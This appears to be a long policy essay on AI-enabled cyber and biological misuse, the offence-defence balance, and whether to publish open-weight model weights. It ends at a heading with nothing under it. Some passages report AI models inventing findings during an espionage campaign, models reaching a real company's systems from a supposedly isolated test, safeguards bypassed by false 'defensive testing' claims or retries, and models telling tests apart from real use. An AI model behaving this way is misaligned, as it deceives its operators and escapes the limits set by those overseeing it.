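In December 2026, AISI reported on a harder network, "Zero Energy", which had automated protection on its computers and no deliberately built route through. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

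These results do not show that the models can break into any well-defended company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the safeguards were off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security team was watching, the network had no real users, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The security company Irregular ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

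Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He also expected open-weight models of similar ability in 2027.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it named GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the group used Anthropic's commercial coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. It also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work.

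GTG-1002 shows that AI can do most of the work in a real campaign. It is weaker evidence about what lone attackers can do, because a state-sponsored group has skilled people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. The group also used a closed model through the service of its developer, Anthropic. Most documented criminal use of AI has also involved closed models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank. Restricting access has evidently not kept closed models from all criminals, though it did allow Anthropic to discover the GTG-1002 campaign.

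In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue" and blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Whoever was at fault, the models' abilities worked on a real company's network as well as in a test.

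Epoch AI, a research organisation, discusses the sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This fairly answers anyone who predicted immediate disaster. However, GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so its launch is little evidence of what would happen if anyone could run a comparable model without safeguards. Attacks can also do a lot of damage without being catastrophic.

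Several governments reported AI-enabled cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026. The European Commission temporarily shut down several applications because of what it called "an AI generated cyber campaign". Investigators reportedly detected ARTEX, an openly available program that uses AI to run attacks largely by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). Canada disclosed a breach of its export permit system that affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says*.

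Canadian officials said that many of the techniques and software flaws were well known, and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster. They did not name the attackers or link the breach to the European case, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026). Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and North Korea using ARTEX. The tool is available to everyone and seems to work against governments, but its known users could already do serious damage. It is unclear how much a beginner could achieve with it.

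### Drones

Hobbyists, farmers and film crews can buy small drones, and armed groups have turned them into weapons. In August 2025, a police helicopter was destroyed in the Colombian department of Antioquia, and at least twelve officers died. Colombian officials described it as a drone attack and blamed dissidents from the FARC, the guerrilla army that made peace with the government in 2016.

A few decades ago, a non-state group would normally have needed a missile or heavy gun to destroy a military-type helicopter. But the dissidents were an organised force with fighters and territory, so the case does not show that one person acting alone could have done the same. The death toll was also closer to that of a mass shooting than to that of the destruction of a city.

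### Novices in the laboratory

Biological weapons could kill far more people, but the cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with them even though it had a trained virologist. If the obstacle was hands-on skill, it matters whether AI can replace that skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

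Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One could use the internet but not AI, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily arise by chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before giving up or running out of time.

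After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The results still make a very large effect unlikely for those models and users.

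Even a modest effect can matter when many people are capable. In the earlier hypothetical case, with a million capable people, the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years was 63%. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance would rise to 75%, or to 93% at the top of the interval. This calculation applies the trial's estimate to real attacks more directly than the trial justifies, because the participants worked on separate, simplified tasks and did not have to find their own laboratory or materials. Completing all three core tasks did not show that a participant could make a virus independently.

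Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. However, more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected novices to find difficult without a teacher. A lack of hands-on skill may be a real obstacle, but the skill may be easier to learn alone than Aum's experience suggests.

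AI seems to help much more with biology done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. It also reports that a leading model correctly answered 43.8% of a set of questions about laboratory problems, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. Newer models may also be more useful than older ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares tests of 2024 models, which found no significant benefit, with a later trial that measured a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4. That trial gave only a descriptive comparison, so chance may explain part of the difference.

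AISI's research is more worrying than the trial by Hong and colleagues. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also said that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (physical experiments) with AI. But Transformer gives no success rate for novices without AI, and some people in Hong's trial succeeded with the internet alone.

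Hong's participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and later models are considerably more capable. No public laboratory trial of comparable size appears to have tested 2026 models. The best evidence on whether AI can replace hands-on skill therefore dates from the summer of 2025, a year before Kimi K3 became available to download.

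## Does wider access help attackers or defenders more?

Companies can also use the AI models that took over AISI's practice networks to search their own software for weaknesses. Wider access to these models therefore helps defenders as well as attackers, and the chance that an attack succeeds depends on the abilities of both. If defenders gain more from a tool than attackers do, wider access to it could make people more secure even though more people can misuse it.

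### The cost of attack and the cost of defence

Security scholars use the term offence-defence balance for the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing or withstanding it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, credit the political scientist Robert Jervis with the foundational 1978 article on the subject. Jervis compared how much each side gets for what it spends, and distinguished this from the advantage of moving first. Later scholars turned the comparison into a ratio. If a state has to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1, which favours the neighbour.

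Jervis, writing about relations between states, argued that when attacking is easy, governments have more reason to feel threatened by one another and to strike first. When the attackers are individuals and small groups, the ratio of attack costs to defence costs matters because it affects how many of them can afford a successful attack. Even a ratio that favours defence protects only people who spend money on it. If an attacker must spend $3 for every $1 spent on defence, a clinic that spends $2,000 on computer security is vulnerable to anyone with $6,000.

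Both sides can also do work once and apply it many times. A thief who finds a flaw in a popular program can use it against thousands of victims, and an engineer who fixes the flaw can protect all of them.

### Why cyber has no single balance

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, thinks the balance between attackers and defenders can be judged only for a specific operation, with a specific goal, between specific adversaries. What the operation is worth to each side matters as well as what it costs. Many policymakers assume that attackers have the advantage online because an attacker needs only one way in and a defender has to guard them all, an assumption Slayton calls "dangerous and deeply misguided".

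Slayton accepts that if both sides are hunting for flaws scattered at random through a large system, defenders are unlikely to find every one before an attacker does. But defenders have complete access to their own system, which attackers lack. A well-run organisation can check software for common errors before using it, keep scanning for flaws and install updates promptly. She blames most failures of defence on poor management, and thinks attackers have done well largely because their goals have been simpler.

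Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence. To damage the centrifuges, the attackers had to know how Iran's engineers ran them, and much of that knowledge is tacit, like the laboratory skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. She does not think such costs make power stations safe, because a determined attacker may consider the result worth the price.

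Her analysis predates AI models that can attack a network by themselves. She found that most of the cost on both sides of Stuxnet came from skilled labour rather than technology, and these models make skilled labour cheaper. That strengthens her objection to a general verdict, since the savings will go to whichever organisations learn to use the models well. Asking about one task at a time is more useful, and there is most evidence about finding and repairing software flaws.

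### Attackers first, defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the balance can change even between the same adversaries if both invest more. In their example, a country that walls off half its border gains almost nothing, because the enemy goes around the wall. Doubling the wall's length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as effective.

They find a similar pattern in the search for zero-days, which are flaws that the developers and users of a program don't know about. Their reasoning is easiest to follow in a toy model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share *x* of them, independently of each other. Attackers then know 100·*x* flaws. Defenders have missed each of these with probability 1 − *x*, so the number that attackers can exploit is:

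**exploitable flaws = 100 · x · (1 − x)**

Giving everyone better tools for finding flaws helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and the two sides search independently. If each side finds a tenth of the flaws, attackers find 10, and defenders have missed 9 of those. If each finds half, attackers know 25 flaws that defenders have missed. If each finds nine-tenths, attackers know 90 flaws, but defenders have missed only 9 of those.

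Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, but in practice somebody also has to repair it. If defenders repair a share *r* of the flaws they find, the number left for attackers becomes 100 · *x* · (1 − *r*·*x*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Exploitable if defenders repair all they find | If they repair 80% | If they repair half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
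| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 20.6 | 50 |

The outcome depends on how many of the flaws they find defenders repair. If they repair 80%, the number attackers can exploit still peaks and then falls as discovery improves, though it never gets close to zero. If they repair half or less, every improvement in discovery leaves attackers with more to exploit.

The toy model leaves out several things that could help either side. One is that two people using the same AI model may find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours defenders. In the extreme case, where both sides find the same 90 flaws, attackers have none left if defenders repair them all, but still have 45 if defenders repair only half.

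It is uncertain how much the flaws found by attackers and defenders overlap in practice. In 2005 Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover a flaw that defenders have found, so finding and fixing it does little to reduce the flaws attackers can use. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the most sophisticated later study supported his argument but did not settle the question. If he is right, the world Garfinkel and Dafoe described in 2019 was near the top of the table, where better tools for both sides favour attackers.

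The toy model also leaves out flaws that developers add later. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little programming experience now use AI to write software, and that poor-quality code is entering programs companies rely on. Defenders therefore have to find and repair flaws faster than developers create them.

The later shift towards defenders does not happen in every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

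- An attack on a fully defended point almost always fails.
- With enough investment, defenders can fully cover every point.
- With less investment, they leave gaps that attackers can exploit.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at one or more points.

Missile attacks on a warship probably don't meet the condition that defenders can cover every point. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time. On average, two missiles out of ten would get through, and 20 out of a hundred. To stop them all, the ship would have to fire so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better against a swarm of attacking drones, because they could hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they call this far from certain.

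### What AI has found

There is now good evidence that AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA finished its two-year AI Cyber Challenge. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, without human help, the competing systems could find, exploit and repair flaws in real open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The repairs are encouraging for defenders, but a project's maintainers still have to check and accept them, and users have to install them.

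Google's AI agent Big Sleep found its first real-world flaw in late 2024. In July 2025 it identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the developers patched it before anyone exploited it. Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. In the toy model, this is a flaw that both sides found and defenders repaired in time. The case shows that AI-assisted defence can work as intended, but a single success is not enough to estimate how often it does.

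The largest effort so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. It gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software before attackers had comparable models. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its secure design. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

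Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company and six independent security firms checked 1,752 of these serious findings and judged more than 90% of them real. Anthropic concluded that progress in software security is now limited by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch the flaws AI finds, rather than by how quickly flaws are found.

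### The queue for repairs

By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 verified serious flaws to open-source maintainers and believed they had fixed 75, according to etn.se's *Mythos hittar 3900 sårbarheter i öppen källkod*. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to hold further reports until they caught up.

Fixes do not seem to have caught up with findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, reported that Anthropic's count of findings of all severities was 26,153 in early September, with 202 fixed. By early November the count had reached 37,966, with 217 fixed. Over about two months, Anthropic recorded almost 800 new findings for every additional fix.

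These totals exaggerate the problem, because maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. Only 7,349 of the findings had reached Anthropic's public ledger by November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The 217 repairs are about 4% of the 5,276 findings left after excluding 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic withdrew.

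The 4% figure may be too low. The ledger covers only the open-source work, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without appearing in it. Anthropic also didn't update the ledger from May to early September, so some repairs may be missing. But even a share ten times higher, about 40%, would be below the half that defenders need in the toy model. Maintainers may still repair many of the recently found flaws, but attackers can act before they do.

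One reason for the delay is that even a wrong or unimportant report creates work. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are real. The two figures seem to conflict, but they may measure different things, because a programming error can be real without being useful to an attacker.

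If maintainers can make only a limited number of repairs, they will fix a smaller share of the flaws they know about as discovery improves. Suppose that in the toy model they can repair at most 20 flaws. Attackers can then exploit 9 flaws if each side finds a tenth of them, 40 if each finds half, and 72 if each finds nine-tenths. Once defenders have found 20 flaws, a better search tool no longer helps them, but attackers still benefit from every unrepaired flaw they find.

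A head start helps defenders only if they use it to repair flaws. If they find 90 flaws and repair them all while attackers can still find only 10, attackers are left with one. AISI estimates that open-weight models are at most seven months behind, and VulnCheck's November count came seven months after Glasswing began. Kimi K3's weak ExploitBench score suggests that defenders may have somewhat longer than seven months, but probably not years.

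The number of unrepaired flaws is a poor measure of damage, however. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used, though others may have gone unnoticed. If maintainers can tell which flaws attackers are most likely to use, they could remove most of the danger by repairing a minority. According to IT Brew, the telecommunications company Verizon found in 2025 that, leaving out errors and misuse, only about one in five incidents began with an attacker exploiting a flaw. Attackers can also steal or guess passwords, which software patches don't prevent.

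Defenders can also stop an attacker who has already broken in. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found the attacks of early-2026 models fairly easy to detect. They also cite network-monitoring companies, which say AI has cut the time to investigate an incident from hours to minutes. In an IBM study, organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security lost on average over $2 million less per breach. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because these organisations may simply be better run, and IBM and the monitoring companies sell such services.

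The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned after Glasswing's launch that attackers would benefit disproportionately, because companies had not designed their patching for so many flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI can ultimately be good for security if defenders adopt it at least as fast as attackers. Both could be right, since Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a pattern in which attackers gain first and defenders later. But the repair figures give little reason to expect defenders to gain automatically, especially in poorly resourced organisations.

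### Why biology may be different

Someone who finds a software flaw has usually learned a good deal about how to repair it, and developers can send the repair to millions of computers overnight. Human bodies can't be updated that way, and learning how to make a virus more contagious doesn't give scientists a vaccine against it. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. This was exceptionally fast, but most people in the world still had to wait until 2021 or later for a dose.

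Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest why the balance might never shift towards defenders. Vaccine makers would have to cover every pathogen an attacker might choose, and an attacker might be able to alter one so that an existing vaccine no longer worked well. Some vaccinated people would still fall ill. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a study which found that the balance in biology favours offence. Slayton's objection applies here too, because a single verdict on biology covers very different diseases and countries with very different health services.

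The best argument for defence is that some measures work without anyone knowing the pathogen in advance. An air filter removes particles from a room whichever virus they carry. Defences against disease don't have to be perfect either, because an outbreak grows only while each infected person infects more than one other on average. If each would normally infect three, but filtration prevents half of those infections and a vaccine prevents 40% of the rest, the average falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. By contrast, one unrepaired flaw may let an attacker into a computer network.

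Early detection helps for a similar reason. If cases double every three days, a health service that notices an outbreak two weeks earlier faces about one twenty-fifth as many cases. Vaccines can also arrive sooner than they used to. Researchers designed some of the COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and testing and manufacturing took most of the following months.

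These arguments are strongest for diseases that spread from person to person. Anthrax rarely spreads this way. The people in danger are mainly those who inhale enough spores in the initial release, and preventing further infections doesn't help them. Filters can catch spores indoors, but only where they are already installed.

AI could speed up vaccine design and attack planning, but both sides then face slow physical work. An attacker has to grow and release the pathogen, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the AI models of mid-2025 helped novices complete work of that kind. As long as laboratory work remains hard for attackers, defenders have time to install filters and prepare vaccine factories. If AI makes laboratory work easy before these defenses are ready, defenders may need billions of vaccine doses to counter an attacker who needs only one successful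 batch of the pathogen.

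## When does openness make people safer, and when does secrecy?

Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its developer first and publish the details some weeks later, so that the developer has time to repair the flaw before criminals learn about it. Biologists who learn how to make a virus more contagious face a similar choice, and so does a company deciding whether to publish an AI model's parameters (its weights). Secrecy may keep this information from attackers, but it also keeps it from many people who could use it to build defenses.

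### The case for openness

One old argument for publishing is that outsiders find mistakes the developers missed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that several kinds of safety and security research require a model's weights. Companies also regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. But weights don't reveal what data a model learned from, and publishing them doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for problems.

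Defenders can run open models on their own computers, so a hospital can use one without sending confidential data to another company. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A closed model may be less useful in an emergency, because its safeguards can mistake a defender's request to analyse attack code for an attacker's.

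Anyone who relies on a closed model also depends on its developer and the developer's government. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge against this dependence, because users in allied countries lost access to two Anthropic models without warning after an American export order in June 2026. Canada's 2026 AI strategy also presents open-source AI as an alternative to depending on a few proprietary systems, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

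Open models can also increase competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, and a small company that downloads them avoids that expense. They add that if everyone relies on the same model, one flaw can affect everyone, as happened with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in widely used computer chips. Open models reduce this danger because they can be adapted in many ways, though the adapted versions may still share some of the original's flaws.

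Secrecy is also useless if attackers can work out the secret themselves. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. Far fewer people could afford to reproduce a frontier model today, so rediscovery is a weaker argument for publishing one, at least until training costs fall.

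### The case for control

A developer who keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but nobody can recall weights that are already public. AISI therefore thinks that releasing the weights of highly capable cyber models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain and waiting does little harm, but waiting can hurt defenders who need the model.

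A developer who publishes a model's weights also can no longer improve its filters when somebody gets past them. The Remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and users may not even need to remove it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Safety tests may not settle whether to publish a model's weights, because publication is permanent and the results may soon be out of date. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that later improvements can make a published model much more capable than it was during testing. Testing is also getting harder, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), because frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

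Keeping the best models closed can also give defenders time to prepare. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and AISI describes this lag as a window for defenders. The lag is of little use to defenders who don't have access to the closed models.

These arguments do not support keeping every model closed. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that open models have clear benefits, and asks developers to weigh these against the risks before each release. It objects outright only to publishing models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explores other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving outside researchers supervised access.

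### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than it helps people trying to stop them. Attackers gain nothing if they would have learned the same thing anyway, or if they can't understand and apply it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who benefits also depends on what researchers publish. A new scientific idea mostly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training.

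Defenders need more than knowledge. Somebody has to work on a remedy, an effective remedy has to be possible, and it has to reach everyone at risk. Software flaws often meet all three conditions, since patches can be quick to write and distribute.

In other fields, disclosure helps defenders less because fixes are slow or don't exist. In 2003, the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, since the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in every affected building. Publishing how to make a dangerous virus does little for defenders if nobody can make a vaccine, and there is still none for HIV. Nuclear research is the clearest case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect people from a nuclear explosion.

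Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed their ideas about publication too readily from computer security, because AI can exploit human weaknesses that are harder to fix than software flaws. In one case, criminals used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited our trust in familiar voices, which is useful in everyday life and hard to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out other benefits, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a publication could reduce security somewhat and still be worthwhile.

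The comparison with computer security is much closer when a model finds software flaws, because developers can patch them. But someone who publishes the weights of a general-purpose model can't restrict it to that use. The same file may help people find software flaws, imitate voices and plan laboratory work, and each requires very different defences.

### How much risk does a release add?

People who oppose a release tend to list the harmful things a model can do, while its supporters reply that criminals could do them already. Kapoor and colleagues try to settle such arguments by estimating marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add to what people could do without them. Their framework has six steps:

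1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six may be right, but they didn't show that open models made society less safe.

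The framework doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images, because people could adapt the models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop. They thought the added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use AI as well. That second judgement assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Maintainers had fixed few of the flaws Project Glasswing found by November 2026, so that assumption would be unwise today.

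### Kimi K3 and the choice of baseline

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 is a good test of the framework. The threat in this example is a criminal of modest skill who has stolen an employee's password and wants to take over a small company's network. Before Kimi K3, this criminal could have used free hacking tools, a weaker open-weight model or a closed model. The existing defences are the company's patches and monitoring, and the safeguards on closed models.

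AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, is a fair stand-in for the company's network, except that the simulation has no defenders. How much risk Kimi K3 adds depends on what the criminal would otherwise have used.

| Alternative to Kimi K3 | Result on The Last Ones | Risk that Kimi K3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Free hacking tools | An expert needs about 20 hours, and a beginner would probably fail | Large for a beginner |
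| GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | 11 of 32 steps on average, no takeovers in ten attempts | Moderate, since Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and took over once |
| Closed models, safeguards on | Not measured | Depends on how often the safeguards work |
| Closed models, safeguards off | 28.5 steps on average, six or seven takeovers in ten attempts | Little or none |

UK AISI and CAISI published comparisons of Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and with closed models whose safeguards were off. Kimi K3 looks almost harmless next to those closed models, but that comparison is the right one only if criminals can easily get round the safeguards. The spies behind the GTG-1002 campaign got round Anthropic's safeguards by telling its model that they were doing defensive testing, but Anthropic noticed them. A criminal who runs Kimi K3 on private computers would be much harder to notice. The most realistic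 baseline is probably a closed model with its safeguards on, which UK AISI and CAISI didn't test.

The company could partly defend itself by using Kimi K3 to look for its own weaknesses, and good monitoring might catch an attack that would go unnoticed on The Last Ones. Kimi K3's success rate is also very uncertain, because one takeover in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the other measures, so it probably adds a moderate risk for small, poorly defended companies and much less for well-defended ones.

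Comparing a new open-weight model only with earlier ones can miss the risk they add together. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of laboratory know-how relevant to biological weapons. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so by that comparison the release added little risk. But the best models, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Together, the open-weight models may have added much more risk compared with a world that had none like them.

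The same thing could happen with cyberattacks. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. If each of its next three successors gained another six, the third would complete the attack, even though no release had added more than six steps. Because small advances can add up this way, Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is sound advice if other developers might also hold back, but if rivals will publish regardless, a developer who holds back gives up the benefits of openness and protects hardly anyone.

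### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release may happen even if every developer is careful and well-meaning. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

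Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe and releasing it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model is about 65%. To bring that risk below 10%, each developer would have to cut its chance of error to about 1%.

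The errors won't be fully independent in practice. If all ten developers rely on the same safety test, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance of a release will be closer to 10%. But the developers with the most to gain from a release may also be the least careful.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by discussing the decision first or acting only if a majority agrees. If at least six of the ten developers had to judge the model safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. Requiring everyone's agreement would be too cautious. If the model were safe, and each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would block it.

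Judging each release by its marginal risk makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Once one developer has published a dangerous model, others can correctly say that publishing a similar one would add little risk, so the least cautious developer sets the baseline for everyone.

### What happened when governments tried to control encryption

Supporters of openness often cite the American government's attempt to control encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only products with keys short enough for American intelligence agencies to break, typically 40 bits long.

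Other people could soon break 40-bit keys too. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for ordinary computers to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days on spare computers to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser. The American version used 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

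The controls failed largely because programmers abroad knew the mathematics and could write strong encryption themselves. PGP, a free American encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, also spread quickly overseas. While officials were investigating him, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which the export rules didn't cover. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his own code and won early rulings on free speech grounds. American software companies also complained that they were losing foreign customers. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

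Export controls on encryption also harmed defenders. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak export keys, so attackers could trick them into using one and then break it. The controls probably delayed the use of strong encryption in ordinary products by a few years, but they couldn't prevent it.

Like encryption, AI models are easy to copy and have many capable developers outside the United States. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, which a fast home connection of one gigabit a second could download in just over three hours. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

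But AI has chokepoints that encryption didn't. Zimmermann could write PGP by himself, whereas training a frontier model takes vast numbers of specialised chips, which few companies have. Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it. Criminals do use it to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom, but they need another tool to break in first, and an AI model may be able to do that part too. The dispute over encryption is therefore good evidence that governments can't contain a model after its release, but much weaker evidence about whether they can control one before then.

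### Positions in 2026

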